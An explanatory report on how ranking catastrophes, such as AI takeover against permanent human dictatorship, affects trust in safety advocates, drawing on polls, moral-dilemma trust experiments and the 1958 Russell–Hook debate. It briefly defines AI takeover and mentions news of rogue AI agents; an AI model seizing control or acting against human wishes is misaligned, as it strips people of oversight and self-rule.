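# How statements that rank one catastrophe above another affect the credibility of safety advocates

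## What a catastrophe ranking is and how its effects can be measured

A catastrophe ranking is a public statement that one disaster is worse than another, or that people should risk or accept one disaster to avoid another. During the Cold War, philosophers argued in these terms about communist rule and nuclear war. Politicians and scientists later compared climate change with terrorism, and people who work on artificial intelligence now compare the loss of human control with tyranny. The speakers usually want some safety measure, such as a treaty or a halt to a technology, and they offer the ranking as a reason to accept the sacrifices it requires. A listener may become more worried about the danger, or may stop trusting a person who talks calmly about accepting a dictatorship.

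In the AI cases, misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control of society against human wishes. A permanent human dictatorship is rule by one person or a small group whom nobody can ever remove, possibly because AI does the policing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. By that definition, a permanent dictatorship may itself be an existential catastrophe, so a speaker who prefers it to a takeover may be choosing between two existential catastrophes. Survey questions can be narrower. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and it is unclear whether their respondents would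 have counted rule by a few humans.

### The parts of a ranking

A ranking can have four parts: the two outcomes, the comparison between them, a probability, and the attached remedy (the action the speaker says the ranking justifies). Many rankings omit the probability or the remedy, and audiences then tend to supply their own.

A catastrophe ranking can compare how bad disasters are or how likely they are. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adults picked up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. These figures rank the disasters by perceived likelihood but don't measure how bad respondents thought each would be. Some statements mention several catastrophes without ranking them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global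 priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't rank these dangers or propose a remedy, which may be part of the reason hundreds of researchers and executives were willing to sign it.

An invented case shows how much depends on the wording. A biologist fears an engineered pandemic and compares it with a worldwide famine. In an interview the biologist might say any of these:

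- "An engineered pandemic would be worse than a worldwide famine."
- "We should accept a worldwide famine to avoid an engineered pandemic."
- "Governments should stop all international shipping for a year, which risks a worldwide famine, to avoid an engineered pandemic."

To agree that the pandemic would be worse, a listener needs only a view about how bad each disaster is. Accepting the famine takes more. The listener must also believe that no third future is available and that the famine really would prevent the pandemic. There is a question of authority as well, since the people who would starve have agreed to nothing. (Psychologists call a choice between two sacred things a tragic tradeoff, and an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary a taboo one.)

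Whether the shipping halt makes sense depends on how much it changes the probability of each catastrophe. Ignoring its other effects, the halt is worth doing only if the reduction in the chance of a pandemic, times the pandemic's harm, exceeds the increase in the chance of a famine, times the famine's harm. Suppose the pandemic would be twice as bad as the famine, and the halt cuts the chance of a pandemic from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of a famine from 1% to 11%. The gain is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 and the loss is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, so someone who agrees that the pandemic would be worse should still oppose the halt. If the halt raised the chance of a famine by less than 8 percentage points, it would be worth doing, even though the ranking would be the same.

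Reporters and opponents can easily shorten "risks a famine" to "accepts a famine", and the biologist then has to defend letting people starve. A probability can also get lost when it is expressed as a figure of speech. The technology executive Emmett Shear compared permanent Nazi rule with a coin flip on the end of all value, and people repeating the comparison can easily leave out the coin flip.

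Merely comparing risks can cause problems, as researchers found with risks much smaller than catastrophes. *Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), says that comparisons help people understand unfamiliar magnitudes but cannot establish whether a risk is acceptable. For example, driving kills about ten times as many people as fire does, but homeowners should still be careful with the stove. In *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, which advised chemical plant managers, Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) sorted comparisons into five ranks by how much they strain trust. Comparing the same risk at two dates was in the top rank, which strains trust least, and comparing unrelated risks was in the bottom rank because an audience may take it to mean that people who drive or smoke have lost the right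 to object to a factory's emissions.

The manual drew on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested its ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's own sample statements. Their judgments did not correlate with the predicted order. In reply, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) suggested in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* that the sample comparison of unrelated risks had been well received because it was offered only to give perspective, with no claim that the risk was acceptable.

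They supported this with a mock trial of a company that had supplied asbestos to a school. All 117 participants learned that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million. Of those given only that figure, 54% found the company guilty. The share was 30% in a group that also saw a table of larger risks, such as diet soft drinks and peanut butter, and read an expert's opinion that the asbestos was no cause for concern. A last group read all of this plus a rebuttal, which argued that accepting one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable, least of all for children who never chose it. In that group, 52% found the company guilty, so the rebuttal had cancelled the effect of the table and the expert's opinion. The trial was artificial, and the volunteers had answered a newspaper advertisement. The companies were also trying to calm people, whereas a catastrophe ranking is normally meant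 to alarm them about the worse outcome. But a ranking can also imply that the lesser harm is acceptable, and in a public dispute someone will usually attack that claim.

### Concern, trust and adoption

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker is expert and trustworthy. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale divided it this way after the Second World War, and later researchers added qualities such as care for the audience. Expertise and trustworthiness can vary separately, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists' credibility slips* treats competence and trustworthiness as distinct dimensions. Slashdot's *Survey Finds Public Perception of Scientists' Credibility Has Slipped* reports that in 2024, 49% of American respondents agreed that AI scientists are competent and 28% that they are trustworthy, compared with 62%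 and 54% for climate scientists. AI scientists therefore trailed by twice as much on trust as on competence. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study of American survey data from 2023 to 2025, traces the poorer overall view of AI scientists to a belief that their work is causing unintended consequences, and an AI researcher who warns of disaster is in a way agreeing with that belief.

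Trust in a speaker is also distinct from both belief in the danger and support for a measure. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, measured all three among US adults. Seventy-three per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet 86% supported making those companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. At least 62% therefore supported the standards without expressing trust in the leaders. This suggests that a speaker can lose an audience's trust while the measure keeps its support, although trust in company leaders as a class is only a rough guide to trust in any one person who issues a warning.

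Surveys need a separate question about sincerity, because a respondent can think a speaker is sincere but wrong. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a mid-September poll of 2,064 US adults for Politico. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

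People can also be concerned about a risk without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list, and only about 2% expected it and included AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate for one of those policies may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. It also tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. The argument was fairly convincing to liberals but failed with conservatives.

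Measured support for a remedy depends heavily on the choices a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Two weeks later Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wanted development to slow but not stop. Adopting a remedy takes more than public support, since a popular measure can go years without becoming law, and a law can pass without anybody enforcing it.

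### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment gives the most direct evidence about cause. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 2,453 American adults to read one of twelve versions of a short newspaper article by a scientist called Dr Wilson. Each version was about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, and it either described only the danger or added a mild or controversial remedy. For flu, the mild remedy was a law to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to have a yearly flu shot. The versions for each subject differed only in the remedy, so a reliable difference in readers' ratings of Dr Wilson must come from the remedy.

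Controversy alone is a poor predictor of how proposing a remedy affects an advocate's credibility. In the corrected figures that Beall, Myers and colleagues published in *Correction* (2019), an advocate lost 0.38 points on an eight-point credibility scale for proposing compulsory flu shots but gained 0.26 for proposing the controversial remedy for severe weather. The controversial remedies for marijuana and climate change made no reliable difference, while mild remedies for severe weather and climate change raised his credibility. The correction fixed errors in the data but did not change the conclusions. Earlier research reviewed in *Advocacy* (2025), an interview study of 47 climate scientists, found a similar pattern. Climate scientists could argue for widely accepted policies without losing credibility, though certain specific proposals were an exception.

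The experiment has limits that most others share. Participants read one brief text and answered at once, without hearing an opponent's reply or reading a reporter's shortened version. Beall and colleagues also averaged nine ratings, including intelligence, honesty and concern for society, into one score, so we can't tell from the result whether Dr Wilson seemed less expert or less honest. He also did not rank one catastrophe against another.

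Researchers can also survey an audience before and after a real event, though this gives weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke at Harvard with the physicist Greg Kestin as moderator. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The event very probably prompted the shift in answers, since little else is likely to have affected the audience in that hour. But Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that people may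 feel pressure to report a higher number just after such a talk. The audience had also chosen to come, about half of them did not complete both surveys, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The two did not measure whether people trusted Soares more afterwards or whether the new estimates lasted.

Repeated polls can show how opinion in different groups of the wider public changes over years. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A national average would have hidden this difference. Polls cannot easily show why opinion changed, because anything that happened between two polls could have contributed.

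Prominent AI figures issued warnings in September 2026, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll from 18–21 September. The warnings may not have caused the rise, because concern was already growing when Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* also reports a Gallup survey, from before the warnings, in which the share who think AI does more harm than good had climbed from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. At that pace, the share would rise about two points every three months even without the warnings. News of rogue AI agents was also circulating in September. And on Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life, opinion had barely changed between March and the end of September. To credit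 a statement with a rise, we would want several readings from before it, identical wording throughout and, ideally, a comparison with people who never heard it.

Historical cases are the main evidence on adoption in the full sense, because experimenters cannot randomly assign treaties. Records can show what a speaker said, how opponents quoted it and whether officials mentioned it when making their decisions. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement, and the speakers already had reputations and enemies when they made it. The selection of cases is also biased. Journalists and historians remember the rankings that caused a scandal and seldom record those that passed quietly, so a set of famous cases probably makes ranking look more damaging than it is.

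The same questions apply to every case:

- What did the speaker rank, and with what probability, if any?
- What remedy did the speaker attach?
- Who heard the statement, and did they hear it whole or in an opponent's version?
- What happened to trust in the speaker, as an expert and as an honest person?
- What happened to the measure: did it gain support, pass or take effect, and is there any sign that the statement made a difference?

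## Experiments on trust in people who would accept one harm to prevent another

Psychologists have long studied how people judge someone who would accept one harm to prevent another. Their examples are much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a hospital director who has one liver for two children, or a bystander who could stop a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. But a speaker who would accept a dictatorship to avoid extinction makes a similar choice, so the experiments give some idea of how an audience will react. Research on frightening messages, and on speakers who argue against their own interest, helps predict whether the speaker will persuade anyone.

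### Taboo and tragic tradeoffs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. Putting a price on a child's life is therefore a taboo tradeoff, while choosing between two children's lives is a tragic one, because both lives are sacred. In their theory, a person who considers a taboo tradeoff looks bad even after rejecting it, because a decent person would not have needed to think about it. Thinking for a long time about a tragic tradeoff should make a person look better, because it shows respect for both values.

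To test this, they gave 228 people a short story about Robert, a hospital director. In the tragic version, five-year-old Johnny and another boy both need a liver transplant, and Robert has only one liver. In the taboo version, Johnny's transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he made it only after much thought. Robert saved Johnny in some stories and not in others. Participants rated how immoral, foolish and disgusting the decision was, among other qualities, on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score.

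| Average outrage (1 to 7) | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: a life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: a life against a life | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation raised outrage in the taboo version by about as much as it lowered outrage in the tragic version. Participants were angriest (5.71) when Robert agonised and then kept the money, and least angry (1.51) when he saved Johnny without hesitation. In the tragic version, which boy he saved made little difference to their anger.

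What counts as taboo depends on the audience. In another of their experiments, students from campus political groups judged the buying and selling of things like votes, body organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were barely annoyed.

Most people in a democracy treat both survival and freedom as sacred, so a choice between them fits the definition of a tragic tradeoff, although Tetlock and colleagues did not test that pair. If their result carries over, an audience should think better of a speaker who has visibly struggled with the choice than of one who calls the answer obvious. A one-line social media post shows no such struggle. But some listeners won't feel torn. Hanselmann and Tanner point out in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people who regard it as absolute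 often refuse to trade it for anything.

Robert also had no third option in the hospital story. But a listener who thinks humanity can survive and stay free will think a speaker who would accept a dictatorship is offering to give up freedom needlessly.

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once it is redescribed as a routine or tragic one. Critics could do the reverse to a catastrophe ranking. Saying that an AI executive who talks about tyranny and extinction is really protecting the company's market share would make a tragic tradeoff look like a taboo one. The remedy an advocate proposes can also change the type of tradeoff. A halt to AI development mainly costs money, so an advocate who wants one in order to save lives is defending the sacred side of a taboo tradeoff, and the opponent who talks about economic growth is in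 the awkward position.

Conflict between two norms can also make people more willing to consider an extreme remedy. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that a taboo on using a weapon in war restrains a person less when it conflicts with another norm, and uses General George Marshall as an example. A ranking that sets survival against peace might likewise make people more willing to consider force, which would win over some listeners and alarm others.

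### Trust in people who would sacrifice one to save many

Outrage at a decision is slightly different from distrust of the person who made it. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) measured trust directly among Americans recruited online. The participants read the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless Adam pushes a large stranger off a bridge to block it. They then read two other people's answers. One said that Adam should push the stranger, because it is better to save five lives than one. The other said that killing is simply wrong, even if it has good consequences.

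The 195 participants in the first study rated the person who refused to endorse pushing as much more trustworthy. The average ratings differed by about one standard deviation (d = 1.07). Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large.

The gap was smaller when participants had money at stake. In a trust game, a player decides how much of a sum to give a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Giving more shows more trust. In a study with real payments, 144 participants gave an average of 59% of their money to a partner who had rejected pushing and 40% to one who had endorsed it (d = 0.46). Ratings may therefore overstate how much people would change their behaviour towards a speaker.

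Further studies changed the details of the dilemma to find out what people were reacting to:

- **A trapdoor.** Adam drops the stranger onto the tracks by flipping a switch, without touching him. The difference in rated trust was still 0.75, so a dislike of physical violence cannot fully explain it.
- **A side track.** Adam can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In a study of 740 people, the trust gap was 0.89 for the footbridge and 0.05 for the side track. Everett and colleagues think this is because the stranger's body is the means of saving the five, whereas the worker's death is a side effect.
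- **A trapped soldier.** Enemy troops will torture an injured soldier to death unless his commander kills him first, and he begs the commander not to leave him to that fate. Participants handed over more money to a partner who endorsed the killing (64% against 51%), although they rated the partner who rejected it as more moral.

Another study, with 292 participants, tested whether reluctance helps. Those who read that their partner had found it very difficult to endorse pushing rated the partner as more moral than did those who read that it had been very easy (d = 0.55). They also rated the partner as more trustworthy, but this difference was smaller (d = 0.31) and could have been chance, and they did not hand over reliably more money. This partly supports what Tetlock and colleagues found about long deliberation, but it gives little reason to think a speaker can win back trust by sounding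 anguished.

The basic result has held up in one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which FORRT's atlas of replications lists as successful in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. But the footbridge dilemma may be unusually damaging to trust in people who endorse sacrifice. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports a pilot study of 272 people in which, for one dilemma, participants put more trust in people who would flood a small town to save a larger one. This dilemma looks more like a catastrophe ranking than the footbridge does, because it is a choice between disasters for whole communities.

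In their main study, Bostyn and colleagues varied five features of a single dilemma, including how many lives the sacrifice would save, whether the harm was deadly and whether the decision-maker had caused the problem. (The last would apply to AI company leaders who warn about the technology they are building.) Each participant first played a trust game with an unknown partner, then eight more with partners whose answers to the dilemma they could see. The features made some difference to trust, but participants' own views mattered much more, as people trusted partners who agreed with them about whether to accept the sacrifice. The researchers excluded 470 people, most of them for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, which left a final sample of 930. Including the excluded people did not change the conclusions.

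This differs somewhat from the 2016 footbridge results, in which participants who endorsed pushing generally showed no preference between the two partners. Both results imply that a speaker who endorses a sacrifice loses trust mainly among people who oppose it. The effect of a ranking on average trust should therefore depend on how many listeners already agree with it.

### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

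The people being judged in these studies were strangers giving opinions about hypothetical trolley problems. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, studied trust in leaders and used real disputes. They analysed answers from 23,929 people in 22 countries, surveyed in November and December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

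The study separated two attitudes that catastrophe rankings often combine. The first, which the researchers call instrumental harm, is willingness to harm some people for the greater good. They tested it by asking whether doctors should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, whether leaders should consider ending a lockdown to avoid the harms it causes, and whether governments should make people carry tracking devices. The second, impartial beneficence, is equal concern for everyone. They tested it by asking whether a country should send protective equipment and medicine wherever they would do the most good or keep them for its own citizens.

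Participants read one leader's position and rated their trust in the leader on a seven-point scale. Leaders who endorsed instrumental harm averaged 3.35, and those who rejected it averaged 4.95. Leaders who favoured impartial help averaged 4.51, against 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first. The gap over harm (1.60 points) was about three times the gap over impartiality (0.53). A person who would accept a dictatorship for the sake of all future generations both endorses instrumental harm and shows impartial concern, and on these figures the trust gained from the concern would not offset the trust lost from endorsing harm. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) had already separated the two attitudes in four studies with 2,086 people.

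In a second task, participants voted for one of two leaders to control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. The estimated chance of choosing the leader who accepted harm was 21%, compared with 50% for the impartial leader. These figures are less reliable than the ratings because nearly half of the participants were excluded for failing the task's comprehension check, and one of the two planned statistical models missed its threshold for significance.

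The study also cannot show whether a leader would have done better by saying nothing, because every leader took one side or the other. Leaders who accepted harm may have lost trust, leaders who rejected it may have gained trust, or both may have happened.

The trust score included a question about whether participants would trust the leader's advice on other issues, so an unpopular answer could also reduce trust on unrelated subjects. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues suggest that leaders think carefully before commenting on dilemmas that policy cannot resolve, because doing so may weaken trust in their more urgent advice. The same concern applies to an AI safety advocate who gives an opinion about a hypothetical dictatorship and then wants the public to listen to a proposal for testing new models.

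The researchers also mention Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, who ranked two disasters in public. Early in the pandemic, he suggested that grandparents might be willing to risk death so that their grandchildren could have a healthy economy. This provoked outrage, as one would expect of a tradeoff between lives and money.

A speaker who loses trust in this way may still seem competent. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought those who accepted a sacrifice for the greater good were more competent than those who refused. An audience could therefore see someone who ranks catastrophes as clever but dangerous.

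### Fear and advice about what to do

Most public rankings are also fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They measured how far attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved towards what a message recommended, compared with a group that saw less frightening material or none. The average effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). They found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

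Messages had about twice the average effect when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work (0.43, versus 0.21 without one). In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high and moderate levels of fear had nearly the same effect (a difference of −0.05), although the estimate was imprecise. An advocate who has already described extinction probably gains little by making the description more frightening.

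A catastrophe ranking mainly conveys severity. Messages that stressed only how severe a threat was had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.39 for messages that also stressed the audience's own risk. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. Different experimenters wrote the messages for different subjects, so other features of the messages might explain the differences between categories, including the difference for efficacy statements.

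About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, and the remedy was often something a person could do alone, such as getting vaccinated or having a medical test. Few people can do anything comparable about nuclear war or AI. The average effect for the 13 samples on the environment and society was 0.24 (interval 0.02 to 0.45), so fear appeals probably work for such subjects too, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A later section describes tests of AI risk messages, which give more direct evidence.

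Tannenbaum and colleagues did not measure whether audiences trusted the speaker afterwards, but a few of the experiments they included varied the speaker's credibility from the start. In one by Fukada, from 1975, women received messages about being tested for syphilis. When the source had high credibility, the effect of fear was 0.58 without an efficacy statement and 0.89 with one. When the source had low credibility, the effects were −0.19 and 0.31. Each figure is based on only 76 women, and two other experiments in the collection gave conflicting results on whether fear was more effective when the source had high or low credibility. Even so, Fukada's results suggest that a distrusted speaker might still have some influence by offering a remedy that people believe in.

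Changing people's intentions is also easier than changing their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

### Arguing against one's own interest

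Everett and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Kreps and Monin found that audiences saw people who argued from consequences as more self-interested than people who argued from duty. Ranking catastrophes is almost always an argument from consequences, so safety advocates who do it may be at a disadvantage if listeners ask what they stand to gain from a frightening claim.

One remedy is to argue against one's own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the power of the courts to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1978 that listeners discount a message if the speaker's interests or audience would have led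 the speaker to say it anyway, so a politician who defends the environment to business supporters seems more sincere than one who defends it to environmentalists.

Adam Berinsky reported a more recent example in 2017, from experiments on the rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican, who had a partisan reason to let the rumour stand, worked better than one from a Democrat. These experiments applied the same idea in a new setting and did not exactly repeat the older ones.

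It is often hard to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. An AI executive who warns of extinction appears to be criticising the company's own product, but listeners may hear a boast about its power. In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans took such warnings for marketing. If the same executive said that human dictatorship would be better than an AI takeover, listeners might also wonder whether the executive would be close to the dictator. A researcher who gives up a job makes a more visible sacrifice, so Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a useful case.

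### Predictions for the cases

These experiments lead to six predictions about public rankings. None is certain, and the cases could count against any of them.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A speaker loses more trust by endorsing deliberate harm, such as an attack, than by accepting harm as a side effect. | Audiences react equally badly to both. |
| Most of the loss is among people who reject the ranking. | People who agree with the ranking also lose trust in the speaker. |
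| Trust in the speaker's motives falls further than belief in the speaker's expertise. | The two fall together, or expertise suffers more. |
| Visible reluctance softens moral criticism but restores little trust. | Reluctant speakers are as trusted as those who never ranked anything. |
| A ranking wins more support for a measure when people believe the measure can work. | Support is the same whether or not the remedy seems workable. |
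| Speakers whose warnings cost them something gain more trust than those who could profit. | Audiences ignore the speaker's interests, or suspect both kinds equally. |

Laboratory dilemmas differ from public statements in ways that could make these predictions wrong. The experimenters stipulate that five workers will die unless Adam acts, and participants are supposed to accept this, but no speaker can stipulate that AI will cause extinction. A listener who thinks the danger is imaginary may distrust the speaker for that reason, without having any view on whether survival matters more than freedom. That would damage the speaker's reputation for expertise, contrary to the third prediction.

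Participants also knew almost nothing about the person they were judging, so they had to rely heavily on one answer to a dilemma. Public speakers have careers, political allies and a record of earlier statements, which should make any single ranking matter less. A ranking could matter more when the speaker has the power to act on it. A philosopher who would accept a dictatorship is in roughly the position of the stranger with an opinion about Adam, while the head of an AI company is closer to the leaders in the pandemic study.

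People who say they would accept a dictatorship would also normally have to live under it, whereas Adam would survive whatever he did. The soldier experiment suggests that consent matters too, and speakers can consent only for themselves. Saying "I would rather live under a tyrant" may therefore reduce trust less than saying "we should accept a tyrant", even if both speakers rank the outcomes the same way.

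Finally, in nearly all of these dilemmas, the person who accepts the sacrifice has to act, by pushing or flipping a switch, while the person who refuses does nothing. Bostyn and colleagues point out that earlier trust studies never separated accepting the sacrifice from acting, although people judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. Many AI safety advocates want companies to refrain from building something, which would put them on the side of inaction. The trolley results may therefore exaggerate how much trust an advocate loses by asking for a halt. They are probably a better guide to reactions when the advocate proposes an attack.

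## Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook on communist rule or nuclear war

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued in The New Leader, an American magazine, about whether communist rule over the world would be worse than the end of the human race. Russell, a British logician in his mid-eighties, had just become president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). Hook taught at New York University and had moved from Marxism to determined anti-communism. Their dispute is the closest historical match to the later argument about permanent human dictatorship and AI takeover.

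### The exchange in The New Leader

Hook began the exchange on 7 April with "A Foreign Policy for Survival". Russell had told the columnist Joseph Alsop that if the Soviet Union rejected reasonable terms for disarmament, the West should disarm alone, even if communist domination followed. Hook thought this advice was self-defeating because Soviet leaders who heard it could get a surrender by refusing every agreement. He wanted the West to keep seeking supervised disarmament while making clear that it would fight rather than submit. He argued that this should deter Soviet leaders because they cared above all about staying in power. He also objected on moral grounds that people who will do anything to stay alive will betray everything else they value.

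The magazine's editor sent Russell the article three days later, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 6733* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's letters. Russell's reply appeared on 26 May. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalled his main argument, that nobody knows the future and that as long as humanity survives, life may become far better than ever before. His example was the Mongol rulers Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, one horrible and the other admirable, who reigned only about a generation apart. Russell admitted that Hook could have found examples on the other side.

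Hook answered in the same issue with "A Free Man's Choice". The exchange ended in July with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", both listed in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004). As that last title suggests, Hook believed Russell had given ground.

Russell and Hook had each ranked communist rule against nuclear war, but both men hoped to avoid either outcome. Russell later wrote that Hook would rather see the human race die out than see Russia rule it. But Hook (1962), in an essay for Partisan Review, called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He expected the balance of terror to hold until both sides could disarm under controls. Blitz (2002) points out in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell, in his writings of the late 1950s, put his hope in a movement for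 disarmament and the abolition of war. Readers who ignored this took him for a defender of capitulation.

### Why the ranking did not settle the argument

As with the biologist's shipping halt, a person could accept Russell's ranking and still reject surrender. Suppose a free world is worth 100 points, communist rule 40 and extinction 0. If resistance carries a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise preserves freedom, its expected value is 90, far above the 40 for surrender. Surrender would be better only if the chance of extinction were above 60%. (These invented figures leave out wars that kill many people but not everyone.)

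The value of communist rule depends heavily on how long it would last. If it were sure to end within a century, and humanity had thousands of years left, its value might be 98, and a 3% chance of extinction would be enough to justify surrender. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would give it a negative value and resist at any odds.

In 1962, Hook gave several reasons why he thought communist rule could last. People who resisted Hitler knew some countries were still free or fighting him, but a communist world would have no such countries. The dictatorship would also set up a fake underground to catch opponents. And a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Anyone who had favoured disarmament because nuclear war was unbearable would then have the same reason to obey.

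Russell's Mongol example is a weak reply to this, since neither khan had weapons or police of that kind. The collapse of Soviet communism between 1989 and 1991 is better evidence for his side, though in 1948 Russell himself thought Russia was highly unlikely to return to capitalism. But the Soviet Union collapsed while rich democracies still existed, so Hook's fear of a worldwide tyranny was never tested.

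Surrender might not have prevented a nuclear war. Hook warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". He had some reason to worry, because communist governments could quarrel with each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

Russell and Hook had little evidence about the chance of extinction. In the early 1950s Russell put the chances of war at six to four. A reviewer of his 1959 book on nuclear war, writing in The Spectator (1959), thought his reasoning implied odds of about three to one on a nuclear war, and suggested four to one. These are estimates of the chance of war, and the chance that a war would kill everyone needed a separate estimate. Russell had written in 1954 that organised war was no longer compatible with human survival. The research on nuclear winter, which Carl Sagan helped to publicise, came only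 in the 1980s.

Hook argued that these probabilities depend on what people say, because an opponent who learns that a country will give in has more reason to blackmail it. This is an objection to announcing the preference, and a government could agree with Russell's ranking while keeping quiet about it. That would be difficult in a democracy, where citizens have to debate the policy in public.

But announcing that one would rather die is also dangerous. In his 1959 book, Russell compared the confrontation between the powers to "chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver known never to swerve will beat a cautious opponent, but two such drivers will crash. Hook's advice was therefore safest if Soviet leaders valued survival more than he wanted the West to value it.

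### Russell's earlier case for threatening war

Critics could easily attack Russell because ten years earlier, when only the United States had atomic bombs, he had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war. In October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation that would grow into a world government. He wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to consider, war would be justified and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". From 1946 he tied the threat mainly to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

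Russell was harsher in private. In September 1945 he wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, though he "should not dream of advocating" it. In May 1948 he told Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that a war would be worthwhile even if western Europe were lost to civilisation for centuries.

A talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948 caused the most trouble. A listener asked about Britain's chances in another war, and Russell named three alternatives if the Soviet Union persisted in its aggressive policy:

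- A war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs would end fairly quickly in a Western victory.
- A war after it had them would also end in a Western victory, but with terrible destruction.
- Submission would mean Soviet government and concentration camps. Russell dismissed this as unthinkable.

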